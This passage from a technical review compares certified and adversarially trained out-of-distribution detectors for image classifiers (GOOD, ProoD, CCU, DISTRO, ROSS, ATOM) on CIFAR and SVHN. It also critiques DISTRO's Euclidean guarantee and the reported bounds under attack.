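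| Average of all 13 measures | 50.1 | 64.1 | 77.1 |

The $l_\infty$ guarantee comes entirely from the discriminator, so adding a denoiser doesn't improve it. The adversarial AUC rises by 19 points, but it is only an upper bound on the worst case, and its gap from the guarantee grows from 4.7 to 23.7 points. In a second comparison, Franco and colleagues trained all methods with the same architecture and outliers, and DISTRO's lead in adversarial AUC shrank to 7.1 points (71.7% against 64.6%).

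The improvement of about 13% over earlier approaches claimed in the abstract is the difference between the averages in the last row. Those averages combine accuracy with AUC, FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, in clean, attacked and guaranteed versions. More than half of the improvement comes from the three Euclidean "guaranteed" measures, and without them the difference is 7.4 points.

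### What DISTRO's Euclidean score measures

Unlike an ordinary GAUC, DISTRO's Euclidean version neither fixes the size of the ball nor uses the unaltered scores of the in-distribution images. For an image with $p > 1/2$, Franco and colleagues take the radius within which the predicted class cannot change, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and insert it into the linear bound:

$$u(p) = p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

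This is a valid bound on the averaged confidence within that radius, but it exceeds 1 once $p$ passes about 0.66, so it is uninformative for confident images. The radius also differs between images. With $\sigma = 0.12$, it is 0.003 for an image with $p = 0.51$ and 0.28 for one with $p = 0.99$.

Franco and colleagues compute the bound $u(p)$ for both the in-distribution and the OOD images and compare the results. Since $u$ increases with $p$, replacing $p$ with $u(p)$ doesn't change how the images are ranked. The resulting AUC therefore measures how well $p$ ranks the unaltered images, not how well it ranks images under attack.

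Images with $p \leq 1/2$ score 0 because they have no certificate. This is the best possible score for an OOD image, whereas Meinke and colleagues give an uncertified image the trivial bound of 100%. Suppose a network gives "dog" 100% on one side of a flat boundary and gives each of ten classes 10% on the other. Suppose also that its averaged confidence is 70% on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 45% on an OOD image. The OOD image scores 0, so the pair counts as a guaranteed success. But moving the OOD image by 0.12 towards the boundary raises its averaged confidence to 79%, above the photograph's. If every pair were like this, DISTRO's measure would be 100% and the worst-case AUC at radius 0.12 would be 0%.

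The measure still gives no valid guarantee under attack when each image has its own radius. An attack may move an OOD image with $p = 0.6$ by a quarter of $\sigma$, which can raise its averaged confidence to 0.69. An in-distribution image with $p = 0.65$ would then score lower than the OOD image, yet the measure counts the pair as a success because 0.65 is above 0.6. The measure is a lower bound on the AUC of $p$ only when there is no attack, and even then only if ties count as failures.

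DISTRO's high score is more simply explained by its denoiser. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.12$, DISTRO's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.8%, compared with 33.9% for ProoD and 31.5% for OE. Without a denoiser, many CIFAR-10 images lose their clear majority class and drop to a score of 0, which lowers the AUC. DISTRO keeps the majority class above 1/2 for most of them. Its high score shows that the denoiser works, but doesn't limit what an attacker can do to an out-of-distribution image, such as a picture of a chimpanzee.

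Franco and colleagues warn that the Euclidean and $l_\infty$ scores are not comparable, because the Euclidean bounds cover both image sets and any positive radius counts. The slope limit holds for all images, although they state that it fails for those with $p \leq 1/2$. The measure could therefore be repaired by fixing a radius $r$, giving every OOD image the bound $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$, leaving the in-distribution scores unchanged, and computing the AUC. With an allowance for sampling error on both sides, the result would be a real lower bound on the averaged model's worst case.

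The second comparison contains a separate error. For ATOM, a network trained on attacked outliers, it lists an $l_\infty$ GAUC of 97.6% and an AAUC of 62.8%. GAUC is a lower bound on the worst case and AAUC is an upper bound, so GAUC cannot be higher, and sampling a thousand images could not produce a gap of 35 points. The FPR95 values also conflict, since the guaranteed figure is 0% but the attack got 51.6% of the OOD images accepted. In the first comparison, a different ATOM network had an $l_\infty$ GAUC of 0%, like every other method without a certificate. It seems likely that the bounds were calculated incorrectly. The numbers remain in the paper's third version, from August 2023.

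### Medians instead of averages

Averaging works for confidence because confidence lies between 0 and 1. Scores such as differential entropy have no fixed limits, so a few extreme values could move the average by any amount. The median avoids this problem. Suppose 30.9% of the noisy copies of $x$ score above some value $t$. If $x$ moves by half a standard deviation of the noise, the tight bound allows at most 50% of the copies to score above $t$, so the median is still no higher than $t$. In general, the median at any point within distance $r$ of $x$ is at most the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the scores of the noisy copies of $x$. For half a standard deviation, this is the 69th percentile.

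In the 2021 published version of their paper, Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing significantly increased the robustness of Dirichlet-based models, while adversarial training had only a minor effect.

ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues tested on the OpenOOD sets, also starts from a median. It computes an ordinary detection score on 25 copies of an image with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. From these scores it takes the median $m$ and the spread $s$, defined as the median distance of the scores from $m$. The idea is that scores are more stable around in-distribution images, so a small spread should count in an image's favour. Some very unfamiliar images also have stable scores, but low ones, and ROSS therefore gives the bonus only above a threshold $t$, which 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed:

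$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m-t)\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\Big).$$

With $t = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and a median of 0.9, the score is 1.2 for a spread of 0.05 and 2.4 for a spread of 0.01. An image with a median of 0.5 has a score of 0.5 whatever its spread.

Stoica and colleagues attacked OOD images to raise their scores, and averaged the AUC over six test sets:

| | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
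| CIFAR-10, plain confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ROSS with confidence | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100, plain confidence | 43.1% | 21.8% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ROSS with confidence | 61.1% | 52.8% | 37.5% |

The improvement needs no retraining, and on a graphics card that processes all 25 copies together, the time per image rises only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. However, more noise makes detection worse on ordinary images. With GEN, another base score, noise of 0.025 gave a clean AUC of 91.2% but only 18.9% under the 8/255 attack, while noise of 0.1 gave 84.7% and 54.3%. With noise of 0.25, the clean AUC fell to 58.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

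These attacks followed the slope of the base score, not of ROSS. An attacker who knows about ROSS could aim for images whose scores are both high and stable. Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averages slopes over five noisy copies of each image, at a radius of 4/255. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUC about 3 points higher. But five copies give a rough estimate of the slope, and a larger sample or a different objective might make the attack stronger.

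ROSS has no certificate, and Stoica and colleagues claim only "empirical resistance" for the median and the spread. Adding a certificate would be difficult. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 2/255, the corners of the ball are 4.3 standard deviations from the image, so a bound on the median would take about a million noisy copies per image. The bonus divides by the spread, so to cap the score, a proof would also have to show that the spread stays above some positive value throughout the ball.

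## Results on unaltered images

Most images that reach a detector are unaltered. On these, CCU and ProoD stay within a point or two of OE for most pairs, while GOOD does clearly worse when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution.

Three papers compare certified methods directly with OE, each using its own OE baseline. The baselines' AUC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 ranges from 91.1% to 96.1%, depending on the network, the training outliers and the training schedule. The fair comparison for a certified method is therefore the OE row with the same source and the same outliers. In the table, the "other CIFAR set" is CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. All values are percentages.

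| Trained on | Source | Network | Training outliers | Method | Accuracy | AUC against SVHN | AUC against the other CIFAR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Meinke and Hein | ResNet-18 | 80 Million Tiny Images | OE | 95.3 | 98.8 | 95.3 |
| | | | | CCU | 94.2 | 98.2 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 8-layer network | 80 Million Tiny Images | OE | 90.7 | 97.6 | 92.4 |
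| | | | | CCU | 91.6 | 97.1 | 93.0 |
| | | | | GOOD80 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 85.6 |
| | | | | GOOD100 | 90.1 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 80 Million Tiny Images | OE | 95.5 | 99.2 | 96.1 |
| | | | | ProoD | 95.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | OE | 94.9 | 97.3 | 91.1 |
| | | | | ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 89.8 |
| | | 8-layer network | OpenImages | GOOD80 | 87.4 | 90.8 | see FPR95 below |
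| | | | | GOOD100 | 87.0 | 62.6 | see FPR95 below |
| CIFAR-100 | Meinke and Hein | ResNet-18 | 80 Million Tiny Images | OE | 75.3 | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| | | | | CCU | 74.1 | 94.2 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 80 Million Tiny Images | OE | 77.3 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| | | | | ProoD | 76.8 | 93.7 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | OE | 77.3 | 92.3 | 77.4 |
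| | | | | ProoD | 77.2 | 91.5 | 76.6 |

GOOD has no rows for CIFAR-100 because its training failed on that dataset. For networks trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the methods score nearly the same. OE and CCU both reach 100.0% in the two papers that tested them, and GOOD100 reaches 99.7%.

### CCU and OE trade places

In Meinke and Hein's tests, OE was ahead of CCU on both near pairs, by 1.1 points with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and 1.4 with CIFAR-100. It was also ahead on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that share no classes with CIFAR, by 1.4 and 2.4 points respectively. CCU was ahead by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

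CCU did best on noise. Meinke and Hein used uniform noise and noise made by shuffling the pixels of in-distribution test images and blurring the result.

| Trained on | Shuffled and blurred, OE | Shuffled and blurred, CCU | Uniform, OE | Uniform, CCU | Test error, OE | Test error, CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.9% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
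| SVHN | 97.8% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 3.0% |

The density models probably explain the perfect scores on uniform noise, since even a crude model of pixel values can distinguish it from photographs. On the blurred noise, CCU led by 7.7 points for CIFAR-100 but trailed slightly for the other two sets, so the density models do not help with every kind of noise. Test error was lower for OE on both CIFAR sets and for CCU on SVHN.

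Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained both methods with their own network and stronger augmentation. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, CCU now scored higher than OE (93.0% against 92.4%), reversing the earlier order, and it also now had the higher accuracy. OE's lead in the first paper had been much larger for networks trained on MNIST digits and tested against handwritten letters, at 3.8 points (95.8% against 92.0%). In the second paper, CCU led that comparison by 0.2 points.

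### Whether a one-point gap means anything

An AUC depends partly on which images are in the test set. With 10,000 images on each side, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard error is at most about 0.3 points for an AUC near 93%. Meinke and colleagues used only 1,000 OOD images per set, which raises the limit to about one point for an AUC near 90%. For example, they measured 87.2% for the published GOOD80 network on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, whereas the full test set had given 85.6%. Comparisons within their paper are more reliable than this suggests, because every method was tested on the same images and some of the error cancels out.

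Scores also vary with training, because a network retrained from different random weights gets a somewhat different score. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. The results for CCU and OE are single values without a spread, so it is unclear how much of a gap comes from the method and how much from a lucky or unlucky run. OE's lead on several near sets is also weaker evidence than the number of sets suggests. Those scores come from only two pairs of networks, and a network that does unusually well on CIFAR-100 images will probably do well on similar ImageNet images.

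Comparing nearly identical methods gives a rough measure of the variation. CEDA and GOOD0 are close variants of OE, and Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all three with the same architecture. Against CIFAR-100, CEDA scored 91.8%, OE 92.4% and GOOD0 92.9%. This 1.1-point range is as large as OE's lead over CCU in the earlier paper and larger than CCU's lead over OE in the later one. Differences in loss and schedule may explain some of the range, but they are small changes compared with adding two density models, as CCU does.

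The OE rows in the table vary just as much. Two of them describe a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and their AUCs against CIFAR-10 are 81.6% and 83.9%. This difference between papers is larger than the difference between OE and CCU within one paper, so gaps of about a point are too small to rank the two methods on photographs.

The evidence for ProoD is better. Meinke and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models five times, using 80 Million Tiny Images because it loaded faster than OpenImages. They found little variation between runs and no significant difference between OE and ProoD on unaltered images. They did not repeat the runs for CIFAR-100, where the gaps are larger.

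### ProoD beside OE

With OpenImages as the outliers, ProoD was ahead of OE by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and behind by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the other three pairs. The two methods' accuracy was practically the same. On CIFAR-10 it differed by 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images.

The version of ProoD that adds the discriminator to a finished OE network shows how much the certificate itself affects performance. Its accuracy equals OE's by construction, and its AUC against SVHN also matched OE's to one decimal place, at 97.3% for CIFAR-10 and 92.3% for CIFAR-100. The small gains and losses in the table therefore come from retraining the classifier with the discriminator, and could reflect either the changed training or variation between runs.

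The order of the two methods can also depend on the measure. These are the FPR95 values for the networks trained with OpenImages, where lower is better:

| | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.7% | 56.3% | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| OE | 15.4% | 52.2% | 37.7% | 81.8% |
| ProoD | 9.1% | 48.0% | 37.6% | 82.2% |
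| GOOD80 | 26.8% | 65.1% | – | – |
| GOOD100 | 87.9% | 84.8% | – | – |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, OE has a higher AUC than ProoD, but at the usual threshold it wrongly accepts 4.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-100 images. Neither result is decisive, though the second would matter more to a user with a fixed threshold.

ProoD's only sizeable loss to OE is 3.4 points, on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. A likely cause is the bias shift, the constant that ProoD adds to the discriminator's output. Meinke and colleagues used a shift of 1 here, compared with 5 for the CIFAR-100 model trained with OpenImages. A small shift gives the discriminator more influence over the final ranking, and this discriminator had an AUC of only 53.8% on this pair of datasets, so it contributed little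 more than noise. The procedure for choosing the shift uses only images from the source of the training outliers, so it cannot detect such a loss on CIFAR-10.

At higher resolution, with nine kinds of animals from ImageNet as the in-distribution, ProoD matched OE almost exactly. Both had an AUC of 96.9% against flowers and 99.9% against cars, and ProoD classified 97.3% of the animals correctly, compared with 97.1% for OE.

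Meinke and colleagues left CCU out of all these tests because, they wrote, earlier work had found no benefit over OE except on images very far from the in-distribution, such as uniform noise. That finding is consistent with the mixed results above, but the omission leaves CCU and ProoD without a direct comparison. Comparing each method's difference from its own OE baseline is no substitute, because those differences are about as large as the differences between the baselines.

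### Why GOOD trails

CCU and ProoD both train an ordinary classifier with OE's loss and get their guarantees from a separate component, so detection on unaltered images depends mostly on the classifier, as it does in OE.

Because GOOD has no separate component, its shallow architecture and its guarantee both lower its performance. With the same source of outliers, OE reached 92.4% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in the 8-layer network, compared with 95.3% and 96.1% in the two ResNet-18 versions. GOOD0, which has the shallow architecture but no guarantee, reached 92.9%, and GOOD80 reached 85.6%. By this estimate, the architecture lowers performance by three or four points and the guarantee by about seven.

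Retraining GOOD with OpenImages did not help. In tests by Meinke and colleagues, GOOD80's AUC against SVHN was 90.8%, below the 93.8% of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained without outliers. GOOD80 also made two and a half times as many classification errors as OE. GOOD100's AUC against SVHN was only 62.6%, which makes it close to useless for ordinary detection, regardless of its guarantees under attack.

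With SVHN as the in-distribution, by contrast, GOOD100's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for OE in the same architecture, and its AUC against CIFAR-10 was only 0.3 points lower. Few of the training outliers that Bitterwolf and colleagues used look like house numbers, so the guarantee does little harm to performance on SVHN.

### Perfect scores on classrooms

With OpenImages as the training outliers, both OE and ProoD had an AUC of 100.0% against LSUN classroom, whether they were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. An ordinary CIFAR-100 network had 76.4%. The CIFAR-100 OE network had an AUC of 77.4% against CIFAR-10, so it was not good at recognising unfamiliar images in general.

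At the threshold for FPR95, OE and ProoD accepted none of the 300 classroom images, but this is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. These perfect scores show that both methods can reject these classrooms after this training, but they don't help to choose between the two. The choice of outliers also matters. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the AUCs for CIFAR-100 were 97.4% for OE and 97.2% for ProoD.

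### Why the near pair stays hard

An ordinary network separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUC of 90.0%. Trained with OpenImages, OE reached only 91.1% and ProoD 89.8%. Even the best of these detectors accepted almost half of the CIFAR-100 images at the threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution instead, both methods scored below the ordinary network's 77.7%.

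The certified components help little here because neither CCU's density models nor ProoD's discriminators separate the two sets well. Detection therefore depends mostly on the classifier, which learns features that separate its own classes and may ignore those that would distinguish a new class.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but its internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on the distance between features had an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, because recognising an animal was enough to rule out airplanes and trucks.

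Training outliers can supply the missing features if they include images similar to the new class, as 80 Million Tiny Images probably does for CIFAR-100. None of the certificates changes what the classifier can learn from its training images.

### Whether confidence measures unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues go further and argue that the approach is misconceived. A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly it favors one known label over the others, but OOD detection needs to establish whether the image comes from a different distribution. An ambiguous photograph of a known class may get low confidence although it is in-distribution, and an object from an unknown class may get high confidence if it has the features that separate the known classes.

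Networks trained on ImageNet made both kinds of error. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is justified. The AUC for separating these photographs from images of unseen classes was only about 60%. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, detectors based on the network's outputs performed at about chance level.

They argue that Outlier Exposure does not solve the problem, because the network can still choose only from the known classes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from ImageNet categories. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on known-class images with a changed appearance, and they also report a significant loss on ordinary test images.

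OE does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In the comparisons with certified methods, it changed CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.0% to 94.9% in one paper, from 90.1% to 90.7% in another and from 94.4% to 95.3% in the third. The drop in accuracy on changed images is a more serious concern, and the comparisons in the table do not measure it. CCU and ProoD train their classifiers with the same kind of loss function, so they may well share this weakness.

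One reply to the main objection is that, by its formula, an ideal OE network's confidence depends partly on the probability that the image is in-distribution. Training with outliers therefore makes the score partly reflect whether the image is in-distribution, which is what Li and colleagues want a detector to determine. CCU and ProoD estimate that probability explicitly.

Li and colleagues also reject density models, arguing that the in-distribution density does not by itself determine how likely an image is to come from elsewhere. They illustrate this with two bell curves of width 1, centred at 0 for the in-distribution and at 2 for the out-distribution. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the first curve, so a model of the in-distribution alone cannot distinguish them. Yet if both sources are equally common, the point at −2 has a 99.8% probability of being in-distribution,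 and the point at 2 has an 11.9% probability. This criticism does not apply to CCU, which compares two densities, although its density models are too crude to separate similar photographs.

Estimating directly whether an image is in-distribution does not guarantee better detection. ProoD's discriminator does this, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 27 points below that of an ordinary classifier's confidence. The need for a certificate limits this discriminator, but an uncertified one in the 2022 analysis of OE also did far worse than a classifier on this pair. When the out-of-distribution classes resemble the in-distribution ones, a classifier's low confidence is an imperfect sign that an image is out-of-distribution, but it works better than a direct estimate based on the wrong outliers.

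The objection still applies when the outliers are the wrong ones, because every estimate of the probability that an image is in-distribution depends on an assumed alternative. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network could assign bottles and cans to the third class, because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably assign hamsters and mice to it, because they are closer to porcupines.

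## Results on images altered by an attacker

Small alterations to the out-of-distribution images change the ranking of the methods. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and SVHN house numbers as the outliers, OE's AUC falls from above 97% on unaltered images to below 4% after an attack. GOOD and ProoD have guaranteed AUCs between 35% and 57% under attack, depending on the version and the training outliers.

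A stronger attack could lower the adversarial AUC (AAUC) further, but no attack within the radius can bring the true value below the guaranteed AUC (GAUC).

### Both bounds for each method

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained every method with the same 8-layer network and with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for those trained on SVHN. Each cell gives the AAUC and then the GAUC, in percent.

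| | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.6 / 0.0 | 13.0 / 0.0 | 11.1 / 0.0 |
| OE | 3.7 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 |
| CCU | 14.8 / 0.0 | 23.3 / 0.0 | 56.8 / 0.0 |
| ACET | 88.0 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 |
| GOOD100 | 58.9 / 56.9 | 54.7 / 54.2 | 98.4 / 98.1 |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, OE does slightly worse under attack than an ordinary network. One possible reason is that OE also lowers confidence on CIFAR-10 images. Its mean confidence on the test images was 85.1%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network, so more of them get lower confidence than an altered house-number image with a confidence near 100%.

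CCU is nearly as fragile as OE on these pairs, and on SVHN against CIFAR-10 its AAUC is lower than OE's. Its density models protect it near noise, but they do little to stop an attack that starts from a photograph.

GOOD's advantage over OE does not depend on the strength of the attack. GOOD80, the version with reasonable detection on unaltered images, has a GAUC of 38.0% against SVHN and 42.3% against CIFAR-100, both far above OE's AAUC. A stronger attack could only lower OE's AAUC further and could not bring GOOD80 below its guarantee.

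ACET trains on attacked outliers but has no certificate, so no such conclusion is possible about it. Its true worst case against SVHN could lie anywhere between 0% and 88.0%, while GOOD100's lies between 56.9% and 58.9%.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and the radius tripled to 0.03, ACET's AAUC fell to 49.1% against SVHN and 34.5% against CIFAR-100, while GOOD100 still guaranteed 50.0% and 46.5%. GOOD100 is therefore provably more robust than ACET against CIFAR-100 at this radius, although ACET is much better on unaltered images. With SVHN as the in-distribution and a radius of 0.06, OE's AAUC fell from 62.5% to 15.8% against CIFAR-10, while GOOD100 still guaranteed 82.9%.

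Meinke and colleagues compared ProoD with methods that they retrained on outliers from OpenImages. The radius is 0.01 throughout, and each cell again shows the AAUC followed by the GAUC. ATOM is another method that trains on attacked outliers.

| | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
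| ACET | 4.6 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 0.0 |
| ATOM | 24.1 / 0.0 | 21.7 / 0.0 | 67.0 / 0.0 | 50.3 / 0.0 |
| GOOD80 | 76.8 / 43.4 | 57.1 / 47.1 | – | – |
| GOOD100 | 36.3 / 34.9 | 49.7 / 48.1 | – | – |
| ProoD | 54.1 / 53.3 | 46.8 / 46.1 | 19.8 / 19.7 | 17.4 / 17.3 |

ProoD has the highest guarantee against SVHN here, and GOOD has a slightly higher one against CIFAR-100. The order against SVHN depends on the training outliers. With 80 Million Tiny Images, ProoD guaranteed an AUC of 48.8%, between the published GOOD80 network at 37.5% and GOOD100 at 56.3%. ProoD has a clearer advantage in clean AUC against SVHN, where it had 98% or more, whereas GOOD100 had 62.6% with OpenImages and about 75% with 80 Million Tiny Images.

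### What a GAUC of 53% means

In random pairs of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, ProoD provably ranks the photograph higher 53.3% of the time, however the attacker alters the house number within the radius. In the other 46.7% of pairs, the altered house number may rank higher. It usually does, since the AAUC of 54.1% means that the attack succeeded in 45.9% of all pairs.

A detector that assigned random scores would get 50% under attack, almost as much as ProoD, but it would also get only 50% on unaltered images, where ProoD gets 98.3%. The guarantee is therefore useful as a lower bound on the performance of a detector that works well without an attack, but it would be a poor reason to rely on the detector against a determined attacker.

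For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, ProoD guaranteed only 19.7%, and the attack succeeded on four out of five image pairs. Part of this weakness comes from the bias shift, which raises the discriminator's output for every image. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers and a shift of 1 instead of 5, ProoD guaranteed 33.9% for the same two datasets.

Of the pairs in the two tables, only SVHN against CIFAR-10 has a guarantee close to the performance on unaltered images. GOOD100 had a clean AUC of 99.7% and a guaranteed AUC of 98.1%, so an attacker can gain almost nothing by altering the CIFAR-10 images. However, telling CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles from SVHN's house numbers is also the easiest of these tasks.

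### False acceptances under attack

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and at the usual one, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the guarantees nearly vanish. Meinke and colleagues measured these FPR95 values for CIFAR-10 against SVHN at a radius of 0.01:

| | Unaltered | After the attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 15.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 3.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
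| ATOM | 33.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GOOD80 | 26.8% | 48.8% | 100.0% |
| ProoD | 9.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

ProoD and OE both accepted every altered house-number image as in-distribution. A tighter certificate would not change this result, because the attack succeeded on these images. GOOD80 appears to resist the attack, but its certificate provides no guarantee at this threshold. The discriminator alone has only a weak bound, and Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can provide useful bounds on FPR95 under attack.

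The reason is that the threshold depends on the in-distribution images with the lowest confidence. On uniform noise, the published GOOD80 network has an average certified bound of 12.3% and a GAUC of 95.3%, so its confidence seems to be about 12% or less on roughly 5% of CIFAR-10 images. A threshold that accepts the other 95% has to lie near 12%. But the network's certified bounds average 67.5% on house numbers and 64.4% on CIFAR-100 images. These bounds are low enough to rank many outliers below a typical CIFAR-10 image, but not below the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest confidence.

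A short calculation shows how high the GAUC must be. Let the threshold accept a share $s$ of the in-distribution images. If an outlier's certified bound reaches the threshold, at most a share $s$ of the in-distribution images can score above that bound. Each such outlier therefore costs the GAUC at least $1-s$ of its possible contribution, and so

$$\text{share of altered outliers accepted} \;\leq\; \frac{1-\mathrm{GAUC}}{1-s}.$$

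For $s = 0.95$, the right-hand side is below 1 only if the GAUC exceeds 95%, and ProoD's is 53.3%. This GAUC does guarantee that the detector flags at least 38% of the altered house numbers when it accepts only a quarter of the genuine photographs, but such a setting is hardly practical.

GOOD100 trained on SVHN does pass the limit. Its GAUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 implies an FPR95 of at most 38% under any attack within a radius of 0.03, so it provably flags at least 62% of the altered photographs. Meinke and colleagues measured FPR95 only for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and animals from ImageNet, and their conclusion should not extend to this easier case.

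Franco and colleagues, who proposed DISTRO, report results that mostly agree with the negative finding. For CIFAR-10, the certified $l_\infty$ FPR95 averaged over eight test sets was 100.0% for both ProoD and DISTRO. When they trained both methods with the same network and outliers, the bounds were 91.9% for ProoD and almost 100% for DISTRO.

The exception is GOOD80, with an average bound of 72.5%. Two of the eight test sets are random noise, which GOOD certifies easily. If it provably rejected all the noise, the bound on the other six sets would average 96.6%. That would be consistent with a nearly useless guarantee on photographs, although individual sets may differ from this average.

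### Two attacks on one network

Both research groups attacked the published GOOD80 network at a radius of 0.01, so comparing their results can serve as a check on the attacks. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AAUC of 48.2%, while Meinke and colleagues measured 63.9% two years later. The certified values were almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.5%.

Each group attacked a sample of 1,000 images, so sampling error is at most 1.6 points on each side and cannot explain a gap of 15.7 points. The later attack must have missed many alterations that the earlier one found. Bitterwolf and colleagues started some searches from altered images that had already fooled other networks. Meinke and colleagues used several other kinds of search, including one that needs no gradients, but they do not list such starting points, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

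Other results from the later attack may therefore also be too favorable, particularly for networks whose outputs are flat around outliers. GOOD80's attacked FPR95 of 48.8% may be one of them. Franco and colleagues used the same attack settings, so their AAUC of 78.1% for GOOD80 is probably too high.

This hardly affects ProoD with OpenImages, because its AAUC on both CIFAR-10 pairs is already almost as low as its certificate allows.

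### Training on attacked outliers

Adversarial training is the main alternative to a certificate. At each step, the procedure attacks the outliers and trains the network to give the altered versions low confidence. ACET does this with OE-like targets. ATOM also selects informative outliers from a large pool. Stoica and colleagues describe ALOE as another method of this kind, but none of the three papers that compare certified methods under attack tests it.

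The weakness of this approach is that the network learns only from alterations that the training attack finds. The Bitterwolf version of ACET used a 40-step search for each outlier. A network can reduce the loss by lowering the true maximum around the outlier, but also by becoming flat where the search begins, so that the search finds nothing.

The ATOM paper reported nearly perfect AAUCs at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published networks at 0.01, less than a third of that radius. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the AAUC was 8.6% for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.2% for the CIFAR-100 network. They call the original result a "gross overestimation of robustness" and attribute it to attacks that failed to find the alterations that fool the detector.

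After retraining on OpenImages, ATOM's CIFAR-10 network reached only 24.1% against SVHN, but its CIFAR-100 network reached 67.0%, more than three times ProoD's guarantee on that pair. The CIFAR-100 network was less accurate than ProoD, however (68.3% compared with 77.2%), and Meinke and colleagues think a more sophisticated attack might lower its score. At a radius of 8/255, its score fell to 15.2%, slightly below ProoD's guarantee of 16.9%.

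An attacker could also make ATOM reject genuine images that it should accept, such as photographs of dogs and cats. When Franco and colleagues attacked its predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs within a radius of 2/255, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 0.0%. They explain that any slight alteration activates the output that ATOM reserves for outliers. ACET kept an accuracy of 69.0% under the same attack.

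### Why ACET fell from 88.0% to 4.6%

The two papers report very different AAUCs for ACET on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, although both use a test radius of 0.01. Meinke and colleagues also tested a third ACET network, which ATOM's developers had published.

| | Tested by Bitterwolf and colleagues | Published network, tested by Meinke and colleagues | Retrained by Meinke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
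| Network | 8-layer network | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
| Training outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 80 Million Tiny Images | OpenImages |
| Training radius | 0.01 | 8/255 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
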